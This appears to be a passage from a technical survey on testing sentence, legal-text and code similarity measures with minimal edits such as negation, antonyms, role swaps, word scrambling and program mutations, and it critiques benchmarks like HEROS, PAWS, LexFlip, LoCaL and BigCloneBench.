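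The two replacement words can still differ in other ways. "Inexpensive" is rarer than "cheap" or "expensive", and an encoder may split it into several tokens. "Cheap" also has a second sense, so "a cheap joke" can't become "an inexpensive joke". A replacement may also fit the sentence poorly, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the intended change.

Antonyms often fit the same slot in a sentence, so word embeddings tend to place them close together. Counter-fitting, a 2016 method described in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), adjusts the embeddings after training to push antonyms apart and pull synonyms together, but it needs ready-made lists of both.

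A researcher can cancel the effect of word frequency by using each replacement word once as a synonym and once as an antonym. When the anchor contains "cheap", "inexpensive" is the synonym and "expensive" the antonym. When it contains "pricey", the two words swap roles. If synonyms score higher on average across the two anchors, the frequency of the replacement words is not the reason.

### HEROS

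Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, used the same-slot design on 1,000 sentences from Reddit. They chose a verb or adjective in each sentence that had both a synonym and an antonym, then made six versions of the sentence. For a sentence ending in "illegal", they replaced that word with "illegitimate" (synonym), "legal" (antonym), "here" (random word) and "illiegal" (typo). Of the other two versions, one negated the main verb and the other negated the chosen word.

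They spent 72 hours picking the synonyms and antonyms by hand, using four dictionaries. Each replacement had to fit the context and match the sense of the original word. For the random words, they took BERT's predictions for the masked word and removed synonyms and antonyms. Some of the remaining words are still related in meaning to the originals. In one published example, "boosted" became "affects", a more general term for the same event.

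Because encoders use different ranges, Chiang and colleagues rescaled each cosine with the average cosine *b* of 250,000 random sentence pairs.

normalised cosine = (cosine − b) / (1 − b)

This is 1 minus the margin, with random pairs as the unrelated texts. They compared 60 encoders, all from 2023 or earlier, and found that behaviour depended mainly on the training data.

| Training data | Typical result |
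|---|---|
| Question–answer pairs | Negated sentences stay close to the original, and typos lower the score more than synonyms |
| Paraphrase collections, including NLI pairs | Negations and antonyms lower the score sharply |
| All 32 available collections, 1.17 billion pairs | Negated sentences usually score higher than synonyms |
| No labelled pairs | Negated sentences stay close, sometimes closer than synonyms |

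The groups also contain different networks, but two comparisons support the explanation. The first three groups all include the same mpnet network. When researchers trained encoders from the last group further on NLI pairs, scores for negations and antonyms fell a lot while scores for synonyms rose.

The third group includes all-mpnet-base-v2, which also scored negations above synonyms in the test by Nikiema and colleagues. NLI pairs made up only 0.24% of the third group's training data, which is probably too little to teach an encoder that a contradiction should score low. Training on question–answer pairs does little to teach an encoder to separate an answer from its negation, because both may be valid answers to the same question.

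Ordinary benchmark scores don't show these differences. Two encoders averaged 81.07 and 81.12 on human-rated similarity datasets, but one placed negated sentences very close to the originals and the other did not. Chiang and colleagues did not assign correct similarity scores to the sentence pairs in HEROS, because a search engine and a paraphrase detector should treat the same negated pair differently.

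Newer models still find antonyms harder than negation on average, as the *ALEE* results showed.

### Numbers and names

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests number substitution using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the correct answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. An embedding model succeeds if the correct answer has a higher cosine similarity to the question than the wrong one.

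Accuracy averaged 54% across 13 models, where chance is 50%. It was 62% for numbers such as 0.8, but only 50% for four-digit integers. NV-Embed-v2 had the best result for any model and format, 74% on numbers such as 0.8. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 70% when the numbers carried a percent sign and 54% on plain integers from 1 to 999. Models built from large language models averaged about five percentage points higher than older encoders.

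Deng and colleagues conclude that embeddings often fail to preserve numerical information, but their test also requires comparing numbers. Neither answer contains the number in the question, so the model has to recognize that 20 is over 15, and cosine has no obvious way to represent "over". An embedding could therefore record both numbers accurately and still fail. Half the questions ask for more and half for less, so a model that always scores larger numbers higher also gets 50%. A direct edit test would compare "owns a 20% stake" with "owns a fifth" and with "owns a 5% stake", and check which pair scores higher.

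Recent embedding models handle names much more easily. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training rewards whatever signal separates texts most easily, which is often a name.

### Role swaps

A role swap keeps every word of a sentence but changes who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 94 sentences that stay plausible when the roles are swapped, such as "The lawyer saved the author". This avoids the nonsense that automatic swaps often produce. The paper's main comparison uses the first two rows of this table, and the third row is added here to show what a balanced test needs.

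| Edited version | Who saved whom | Jaccard with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| "The author saved the lawyer" | Reversed | 1.00 |
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | Same | 0.67 |
| "The lawyer was saved by the author" | Reversed | 0.67 |

The first row overlaps more with the anchor than the second does, so a measure that prefers it may be responding to wording or to sentence structure. Because the second and third rows contain exactly the same words, a measure that scores the second row higher must be using word order.

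Denning and colleagues asked 120 people, mostly students, to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100. The ratings depended on who did what in each sentence. In four language models, the newest from 2023, the similarity of the internal representations depended on whether the sentences shared a grammatical structure, but not on whether the roles were the same or reversed. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked the roles reliably. So the models extracted information about roles, but it had little influence on the representation of the whole sentence.

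Embedding models may store more information about which noun fills which role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructed the embeddings of simple subject–verb–object sentences from a list of which noun filled which role. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the reconstruction explained 96% of the variation on ordinary test sentences and 94% on sentences with a noun in a role it had never filled during training. The nouns themselves could account for most of that variation, so we can't infer from a high percentage how far the cosine similarity falls when two nouns change places.

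### PAWS and word scrambling

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the best-known collection of such pairs. It addresses the problem that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning. In an existing collection of Quora question pairs, only about 20% of the pairs with identical words differed in meaning, so a model could learn to label all such pairs as paraphrases.

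To make foils, a program labels each word in a sentence by its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. It then refills each slot with words from the same sentence that have the same label, and uses a language model to select the most natural result. The program discards that sentence if it is much less probable than the original. Only about 3% of sentences yielded a usable candidate. Annotators corrected or rejected the candidates, and five people judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. The main experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

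Scrambling alone would have made an unbalanced test, since 88% of the scrambled Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore added paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. A model could then learn to recognise translated sentences and label every pair containing one a paraphrase, so they also paired the scrambled version of a sentence with the back-translation of the original. If scrambling changed the meaning and translation did not, the pair is a non-paraphrase that contains a translated sentence. The full collection has 108,463 pairs.

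| Model | Trained on Quora, tested on Quora | Trained on Quora, tested on PAWS | Trained on both, tested on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

These PAWS results are for the part built from Quora questions, where about 31% of the pairs are paraphrases. Answering "paraphrase" every time would score about 31%, so BERT's 33.5% suggests that it labeled nearly every pair a paraphrase. BERT then learned to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases with about 12,000 examples, without losing accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs. The word counter learned almost nothing, as expected, since the two sentences in a pair contain the same words.

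Whether BERT learned to use the meaning is less certain. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, noticed that in the Quora part of PAWS, sentence pairs whose words had moved further tended to be non-paraphrases. A classifier that saw only this distance, divided by the length of the longer sentence, was right 71% of the time. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so the distance cue is too weak to explain the 80% to 91% that their trained models reached.

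They also tested the trained models on 410 pairs of reversed two-word phrases, such as "law school" and "school law", and compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings. Training on the scrambled questions in PAWS did not improve agreement with the human ratings, and slightly reduced it for most models.

### Later models on PAWS

BERT reads both sentences together, whereas an embedding model reads each one alone. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026; not the Deng of the number study) compared the two approaches on English pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. Deng first matched the word overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so counting shared words gave an AUROC close to 0.5.

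| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 19 embedding models, cosine | Mostly 0.55 to 0.65, highest 0.70 |
| BGE-reranker-large, which reads both texts together | 0.94 |
| Jina and MS-MARCO rerankers, which also read both together | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Classifier on the activations of a language model reading both sentences | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| The same, with the second sentence replaced by an unrelated one | About 0.50 |

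The fourth row covers Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The last row is a control. A classifier that relied on the format or on single sentences would still have worked after the replacement. The weaker rerankers read both sentences together but still do poorly, because they learned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, and a scrambled sentence usually is.

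To check whether the high AUROC came from quirks of PAWS, Deng trained the classifier only on Quora pairs and applied it to PAWS, where its AUROC was 0.83 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.70 with Mistral. At least part of what the classifier uses is therefore not specific to PAWS.

These results don't conflict with the triplet accuracies above 90% that Li and colleagues reported for several models on PAWS sentences. Their triplets compare a PAWS paraphrase with a newly edited foil, so they don't test whether a model can separate PAWS's own scrambled pairs.

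A vector can encode whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the claim in the title of Deng's paper, that embeddings don't come with sameness of meaning, needs qualifying. After training on PAWS, three embedding models reached 0.87 to 0.93. But the gain did not carry over to Quora pairs with matched overlap, where the same models fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. Their correlation with human similarity ratings also fell, from about 0.88 to about 0.61.

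The failure also affected a simulated question-answering system in which some stored sentences had a scrambled twin in the same database. When a query had such a twin, cosine ranked the right sentence first only 47% of the time. When the right sentence was missing and only the twin was present, the system answered anyway in 99% of cases. Using cosine to find ten candidates and then combining it with the joint classifier raised overall accuracy from 71% to 90%.

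LLM judges also read both texts together, but their answers can fail to reflect information present in their activations. Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 when asked for a yes or no. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B reached only 0.61, although the classifier reached about 0.90 using their activations. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges and embedding models may do better.

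### LexFlip: one-word edits to the law

In law, a single word can decide who has to do what. Baral built LexFlip to test whether measures used to check simplified legal text respond to such words. The usual tests of these measures require a sentence to score highest with itself and lowest with an unrelated sentence. Any measure that counts shared words passes both tests, because an unrelated sentence differs from the original in both wording and meaning.

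LexFlip contains 373 edits to French sentences from two Quebec statutes, on automobile insurance and highway safety. The edits replace *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), swap the insurer and the insured, remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, turn "all" into "certain", or exchange "before" and "after". A smaller group, reported separately, includes swaps of "and" and "or". A grammar check removes edits that read badly. The average token Jaccard is 0.93, the value the formula above gives for one replacement in a sentence of about 28 distinct words.

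Baral scored each sentence against itself, its edited version and an unrelated legal sentence, and computed the margin from the three averages.

| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, the highest of the seven embedding and BERTScore measures | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
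| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2, the lowest of the seven | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore measures were less sensitive to the edit than simple word counting. Only the NLI model scored the edited sentence more like an unrelated sentence than an identical one.

The NLI score has to cover both directions, because a duty normally implies a permission. "The driver must stop" entails "The driver may stop", so a change from "must" to "may" can be detected only by testing whether the edit entails the original. Edits from "may" to "must" need the opposite test. The two directions alone had margins of 0.424 and 0.473. Using the lower of the two probabilities for each pair raised the margin to 0.670.

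This measure would have failed the usual checks. The NLI model gave sentences an average entailment probability of 0.78 with themselves, and only 1.3% of identical pairs passed the customary 99% threshold. Baral sensibly recommends reporting that check without using it to exclude measures, but the low scores also raise the question of how the model would score a faithful rewording.

Some edits were much harder than others. The table gives the margin for each type, averaged over 13 measures.

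| Edit | Number of items | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "not" | 21 | 0.333 |
| Before ↔ after | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount × 10 | 21 | 0.256 |
| Must → may | 82 | 0.241 |
| May → must | 111 | 0.167 |
| All → certain | 42 | 0.153 |
| And ↔ or | 53 | 0.069 |
| Insurer ↔ insured | 14 | 0.035 |

Most of the 13 measures hardly react to any edit, so these averages depend mainly on the judge and the three NLI scores. Even those four must have reacted little to the swap of insurer and insured, because their average margin was at most 13 × 0.035 / 4, or about 0.11. That maximum assumes the other nine had a margin of 0, the lowest they can have, since they always give identical texts their highest score. Swapping these two words reverses who owes what to whom, much like a role swap, but 14 items are too few for a firm conclusion.

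### The judge's prompt

The judge's margin depended heavily on its instructions. Its rubric, taken from a study in which law students rated simplified clauses, deducts one point out of ten for each legal error. A reversed clause contains one error, so it can lose few points, and the edited sentences averaged 6.69. In a separate comparison with the same model, the rubric gave a margin of 0.421, while a bare instruction without the list of error types gave 0.687, level with two-way NLI. Repeating a prompt changed the margin by only 0.002. Baral doesn't explain why the rubric gave 0.421 here and 0.370 in the main results.

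The judge also scored the two directions of the modal swap differently, averaging 4.72 out of 10 when "may" replaced "must" and 8.02 for the reverse. Baral interprets this as a judgment of how serious the change is. Another possibility is that the judge responds strongly to the word "must" itself. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that when weaker expressions replaced "must" or "have to", language models inferred far fewer obligations, even in situations that did involve a duty. A judge with this bias would do well on LexFlip but might still give a low score to a clause that expressed the same duty in other words.

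### Agreement with human ratings

Baral also compared the measures with the students' ratings of 297 insurance clauses simplified by GPT-4 Turbo. The correlations come from a test portion of 89 clauses.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | LexFlip margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore with FlauBERT | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| Two-way NLI | 0.395 | 0.670 |

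The difference in length agreed with the ratings better than any embedding, BERTScore or NLI measure, and slightly better than one student agreed with the average of the other four (0.597). It had the smallest margin of all 13 measures. The rating method explains much of this agreement. Students deducted a point per error, and the most common error was leaving something out, which makes a clause shorter. Choosing a measure by its correlation with these ratings would therefore favor length difference over the NLI model.

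Across the 13 measures, the rank correlation between agreement with people and LexFlip margin was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75. The interval is too wide to show whether the two are related. The students disagreed a great deal, with three giving an average of 7.61 and the other two 4.34.

LexFlip's labels are assigned by definition, and no lawyer checked whether each edit changed the law. This is a small worry for "must" and "may", and Baral separates the less clear-cut edits. The NLI result needs more caution because the edits resemble the negations, antonyms and quantifier changes common in NLI training data. Its margin of 0.670 may partly reflect the model's familiarity with such sentences.

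The test also lacks a meaning-preserving control of the kind Yang and colleagues recommend, as Baral acknowledges. Replacing *doit* with *est tenu de* (is required to) would provide one. If the two-way NLI score dropped nearly as far for that edit as for the change to *peut*, its high margin would mean only that it reacts to changes in legal wording.

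## Tests on program code

Researchers can label an edited pair of programs by running both and comparing their outputs, instead of asking annotators what the two texts mean. LexFlip's labels rest on definitions because nobody can run a statute to find out whether an edit changed its effect. It is also easier to change form and behaviour independently in code than in ordinary language. For example, a programmer can rewrite every line of a function without changing its output, or break the function by changing one character.

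### Clone types and a worked example

Software engineers call similar pieces of code "clones" and usually sort them into four types. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) gives the common definitions.

| Type | How the two pieces of code differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only in spacing, layout and comments |
| 2 | Also in names and in literal values such as numbers |
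| 3 | Also in some statements, which someone has added, changed or removed |
| 4 | In their syntax generally, although they implement the same functionality |

The boundaries between clone types are disputed. A 1993 definition of Type 3 covers code that someone has changed slightly "to tailor it to some new function", so two Type 3 clones need not behave alike. Later definitions don't specify how many statements can change before Type 3 becomes Type 4. An edit test therefore has to establish separately how much the code's form has changed and whether its behaviour has changed.

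This invented function adds up a list, counting any item above 10 as 10, so it returns 24 for [4, 10, 25].

```
def capped_total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 10:
            s += 10
        else:
            s += x
    return s
```

The table shows how seven edits affect that result and the token Jaccard. Names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks all count as tokens.

| Edit | Result for [4, 10, 25] | Jaccard with the original |
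|---|---|---|
| Add the unused line `unused = 0` (dead code) | 24 | 0.95 |
| Change `>` to `<=` and swap the two branches | 24 | 0.89 |
| Rename `xs`, `s` and `x` | 24 | 0.71 |
| Replace the `for` loop with `while i < len(xs)` | 24 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite as `return sum(min(x, 10) for x in xs)` | 24 | 0.52 |
| Change `>` to `<=` and leave the branches alone | 45 | 0.89 |
| Change `>` to `>=` | 24 | 0.89 |

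The second and sixth versions contain the same tokens, each the same number of times, but in a different order, like the snake and tiger sentences. A measure that only counts tokens therefore can't tell which one still works. The last edit looks like a bug but doesn't change the result for lists of whole numbers, because an item equal to 10 adds 10 on either branch. Researchers call a mutation that leaves the behaviour intact an equivalent mutant.

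### How code measures compare two programs

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, whose nodes stand for parts such as a loop, a condition or a variable. Tree edit distance is the lowest cost of turning one tree into the other by inserting, deleting and renaming nodes. A measure called TSED converts this distance into a similarity, using the formula given in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*

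TSED = max(0, 1 − distance / number of nodes in the larger tree)

If the example function's tree had 30 nodes and the flipped comparison changed one of them, counted as one edit, the score would be 0.97.

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores: ordinary BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives keywords more weight, the match between the syntax trees, and the match between the data flows (which variables get their values from which others). CrystalBLEU computes BLEU after removing the token sequences that are most common in a collection, since even unrelated programs share those. RUBY compares graphs of how statements depend on one another. If it cannot build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if it cannot build those, it compares tokens. Its scores for two pairs of programs may therefore come from different calculations.

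CodeBERTScore is BERTScore with a model pre-trained on code. CodeScore is a large language model trained on the results of running programs, so it can estimate how similarly two programs behave without running them. Code embedding models work like text embedding models.

### What running the programs can show

Two programs that agree on every test may still differ on an input that nobody tried. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, which follows from a theorem that Rice proved in 1953. Researchers therefore use tests as a substitute, and the number of tests matters a great deal. If an edit changes the output on a share *q* of all inputs, *n* inputs drawn at random will miss the change with probability

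(1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.01, three tests miss the change 97% of the time, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time, and 2,000 tests almost never miss it. With *q* = 0.001, even 2,000 tests miss it 14% of the time.

Fuzzing supplements small test suites by automatically generating many inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, used it to label the pairs in their benchmark LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"). One of its source collections, MBPP, supplies only three tests per problem. Dristi and Dwyer ran each pair of functions on 2,000 generated inputs and each pair of whole programs on 1,000, and repeated this five times. Purely random inputs would often be invalid, since a function may expect, for example, a sorted list together with its length. GPT-4 therefore wrote constraints on the inputs for each problem, and the researchers checked them by hand.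 A pair's functional similarity is the average share of inputs on which the two programs give the same output.

That share depends on the inputs. Dristi and Dwyer's opening example is a function that checks whether a text is a palindrome by comparing each letter with its mirror image and returning False at the first mismatch. The mutated version returns False at the first match, and they give the pair a functional similarity of 0.00. But both versions return False for "abc", because its first and last letters differ and its middle letter matches itself, so the true share over ordinary strings must be above zero.

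### Edits that were supposed to preserve behaviour

Code edits published as behaviour-preserving need the same checking. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 such transformations in 28 papers. The most common was renaming variables (25 papers), followed by adding dead code (12). Nine papers converted `for` loops to `while` loops, and three swapped the branches of a condition.

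Hort and colleagues wanted to reuse existing code edits on Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled as vulnerable or not. Four papers had published code for several transformations that worked on C or C++, and 39 of these were applicable. The team checked up to 20 edited functions per transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed the behaviour of at least one function, which left 16.

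Some failures came from cases the original developers had probably not encountered. One transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter into the first of two loops that used it, which left the counter undeclared in the second. Another renamed variables without accounting for the assembly code inside some functions. A single bad result excluded a transformation, so the 23 excluded ones may work well on other code. The 16 that passed may still be unsafe, because a transformation that fails on 5% of functions would pass 20 checks with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

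Hort and colleagues then tested two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, both released before 2023. The confirmed edits changed their predictions in 49% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would disagree, even though some edits altered only spacing or comments. A majority vote that included the edited versions lowered VulBERTa's accuracy from 64.7% to 51.4%, below the roughly 54% it would get by always answering "not vulnerable". The detectors may be that fragile, but a difference in how the edited code was formatted for them could have had the same effect. Passing unedited functions through the same tools would help separate the two explanations.

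Most published edits are simple. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) had language models invent harder ones. A model wrote several implementations of each of 20 new edits, and the researchers kept the one that most increased a clone detector's distance between the original and edited programs while the edited programs still passed their unit tests. They then searched for the most damaging combinations of edits. On a detector built from CodeBERT, where clones should have a distance of 0 and other pairs 1, the average distance was 0.947, compared with 0.243 for edits from earlier work. On the newer embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the average was above 0.8. These are worst cases found by a search, and they look more like deliberate obfuscation than ordinary programming, so they don't show how often a detector fails on code that people normally write.

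### LoCaL

LoCaL contains 3,117 pairs of Python programs, each pairing a program from an existing collection with an altered version of it. Some altered versions run faster but should behave the same, and GPT-4 wrote most of those. The others are mutations. Surface similarity is the average of an edit-distance score and a syntax-tree score.

| Altered version | Pairs | Surface similarity | Functional similarity |
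|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 465 | 0.644 | 0.985 |
| Mutated | 2,652 | 0.922 | 0.093 |

The tree score must average at least 0.84 on the mutated pairs to give 0.922, but a syntax-tree measure averaged 0.22 on the mutated programs of Nikiema and colleagues. Measures with the same name can evidently use very different calculations.

Dristi and Dwyer tested four code measures in two experiments. In the first, they scored 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that behave the same, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and surface similarity. A measure of behaviour alone should have a correlation of zero. In the second, they compared the average scores of pairs that behave the same with the average scores of two kinds of pairs that don't: solutions to different problems, and mutated programs that gave a different output on every test input.

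| Measure | Correlation with surface similarity | Same behaviour | Different problems | Mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four measures distinguished programs that behave the same from solutions to different problems, but all four scored mutated programs highest. CrystalBLEU's developers had reported its distinguishability, the average score for equivalent pairs divided by the average for non-equivalent pairs. This ratio fell from 8.60 when the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems to 0.40 when they were mutated programs. The 8.60 somewhat overstates the separation, because dividing by a number as small as 0.05 gives a large ratio.

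The second experiment has the overlap confound described earlier, because the mutated programs are near copies of the originals and the equivalent ones are rewrites. The mutated programs' higher similarity scores therefore show that form outweighs behaviour in these scores, but not that the measures ignore behaviour. Comparing the mutated programs with renamed copies, which also look close to the originals but behave the same, would test whether they do.

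Dristi and Dwyer also report the average absolute difference between each measure's score and the functional similarity. It ranged from 0.08 (CodeScore) to 0.57 (CodeBERTScore) on an older test set, and rose to between 0.73 and 0.80 on LoCaL. These figures are a poor guide to quality because mutated pairs, whose functional similarity is close to 0, make up 85% of LoCaL. A measure that returned 0 for every pair would be useless, but its error would be only 0.23, lower than that of all four measures.

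Retraining CodeScore on LoCaL pairs cut its error on held-out LoCaL pairs from 0.46 to 0.07 and raised its error on the older test set from 0.44 to 0.48. The retrained model may have learned more about behaviour, or it may have learned to mark down near copies, because the closest-looking pairs in LoCaL nearly always behave differently. The image-caption models trained on foils marked down close paraphrases in the same way.

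### The labels in BigCloneBench

Tests built from natural code depend on labels that somebody assigned, and those labels may not mean what researchers assume. BigCloneBench, the best-known collection, contains about 8.6 million pairs of Java methods labelled as clones. Its judges looked at one method at a time, without comparing pairs, and decided whether it performed one of 43 tasks, such as copying a file. A program then paired all the methods with the same label. Because the instructions allowed a method to do other, unrelated things as well, a method that copies a file as a minor step could be labelled a clone of one whose whole purpose is copying files.

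About 95% of the pairs are in the category with the least textual similarity, where the methods share less than half of their lines or tokens. Many researchers have used this category to train and test detectors of Type 4 clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 of these pairs and independently judged whether the two methods in each pair had the same main purpose. After discussing their disagreements, they estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in the category did not have the same main purpose (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). They accepted only 10 of the 211 "copy file" pairs as true clones. Counting every pair they had initially disagreed on as a true clone still gave an estimate of 84.4%.

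How many labels are false depends on what counts as the same functionality. BigCloneBench was built to measure how many clones traditional tools find, not to test models of behaviour, and by its looser criterion a shared subtask is enough. Some labels are false even by that criterion. Both reviewers found that 219 of the 779 sampled methods did not perform the labelled task at all. Of the methods labelled as transposing a matrix, one computes distances between points and another generates a random graph. As an illustration, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculate that if all the sampled methods were paired with one another, 48% of the pairs would be wrong even by the looser criterion.

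The stricter definition also has borderline cases. The two reviewers at first disagreed on 22 of 37 pairs of methods that compute a secure hash, a short code derived from a text. They decided that methods with different hash algorithms or output formats could still count as similar, which would not suit someone who needs one method to replace the other.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that the problem could affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed, many of which report F1 scores above 0.9. A detector that labelled every pair a clone would have an F1 score of 0.984 on the full collection, because only 3% of the labelled pairs are non-clones. They tested seven recent embedding models, whose AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 on a balanced version of BigCloneBench and at least 0.93 on six other collections. This fits their diagnosis, although the other collections are also easier,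 because most take their non-clones from solutions to different problems, which a model can separate by topic.

### What code embeddings encode

In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether one embedding can represent both what a program does and how its author wrote it. They tested 14 models on two search tasks. In the first, the model was given a program and had to find a solution to the same problem in another language, using a set of 3,712 problems with solutions in C++, Java and Python. In the second, it had to find another program by the same author, among 50 authors per language. A search succeeded if a correct program was among the first ten results.

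They also measured how far behaviour-preserving edits moved the embeddings. GPT-5.4 rewrote 100 short programs in each language in five ways and at three strengths. They kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and a second language model confirmed it, and they checked a fifth of the rewrites by hand. That left 4,500 pairs. The shift, shown here for the strongest edits, is 100 × (1 − cosine similarity).

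| Model | Same problem | Same author | Shift: loops and conditions | Shift: dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 0.996 | 0.481 | 7.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.991 | 0.323 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Doubao-Large | 0.865 | 0.601 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI Ada-002 | 0.504 | 0.933 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 0.142 | 0.973 | 11.3 | 30.7 |
| UniXcoder | 0.126 | 0.888 | 16.7 | 45.3 |

Across the 14 models, those better at finding code for the same problem tended to be worse at finding code by the same author (correlation −0.932). Random retrieval would also score higher on the author task. With 50 equally prolific authors, ten random results would include code by the right author about 18% of the time, so Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score of 0.323 is weak.

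The conflict between capturing a program's algorithm and capturing its author arises mostly when embeddings are compared by cosine similarity. When Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's embeddings, the correlation between the models' scores for predicting the algorithm and for predicting the author was only −0.473. Doubao-Large was the best at predicting algorithms in two of the three languages and still had an F1 score above 0.92 for authorship in all three. An embedding can therefore contain both kinds of information. Similarly, CLIP's text embeddings contained information about negation that barely affected the similarity score.

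Rewriting loops and conditions moved the embeddings least, and adding dead code moved them most for every model in the table. Sun and colleagues conclude that models good at finding programs for the same problem are less affected by implementation details. The group averages fit this conclusion, but the shifts are not adjusted for each model's range of scores. Ada-002's embeddings moved far less than CodeR's under both edits, although it found programs for the same problem only half as often. The study also has no edits that change a program's behaviour, so a small shift could mean that a model ignores implementation details or that its embeddings barely move under any edit. Reporting margins and adding a set of mutated programs would help distinguish these cases.

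### Behaviour, algorithm or copying

Whether a score for two programs is right depends on the question the user wants to answer.

| Pair | Do they behave the same? | Do they use the same algorithm? | Did someone copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program and a copy with renamed variables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program and a copy with one flipped comparison | No | Nearly | Yes |
| A bubble sort and a merge sort by two students | Yes | No | No |

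LoCaL counts a high score for the second pair as an error, but a teacher looking for plagiarism wants a high score there. For the third pair, LoCaL counts a low score as an error, while the teacher wants a low one. IRPlag, one of the two collections used in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, pairs each of seven original solutions to programming exercises with copies and with independent solutions to the same exercise. A perfect measure of behaviour would give every correct solution the same score, so it would separate copies from independent solutions no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

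Token-based measures did much better than that when the study pooled its collections. With comments and import statements removed, CrystalBLEU had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.864 for Dolos and 0.777 for JPlag, both dedicated plagiarism tools. CrystalBLEU's distinguishability had fallen furthest on mutated programs. The unusual shared sequences it emphasises are good evidence of copying but a poor guide to whether programs behave alike. CodeBERTScore did poorly on both tasks, and it scored both plagiarised and independent pairs above 0.99.

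The study divides plagiarism into six levels, which use many of the same behaviour-preserving edits as the tests above. Level 1 changes only comments and spacing, level 2 renames identifiers and level 3 changes declarations. Level 4 splits or merges functions, level 5 replaces control structures, for example a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and level 6 rewrites the decision logic.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
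|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dolos | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| JPlag | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

JPlag may have had an advantage, because the other collection's creators used it when they first labelled their pairs. At level 6 it still ranked copies with rewritten logic no higher than independent solutions.

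## What the results say about understanding

A similarity score can miss information that an embedding holds, such as who wrote a program. A high score for a negated sentence is therefore not enough to show that the model fails to understand negation. That conclusion combines four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The score tracks meaning | An edit test that checks both invariance and sensitivity |
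| The embedding contains the information | A classifier trained on the embeddings, with controls for what the classifier itself learns |
| The model uses the information | A change to the model's internal activations that alters its output in the predicted way |
| The model understands the sentence | Disputed, because people define understanding differently |

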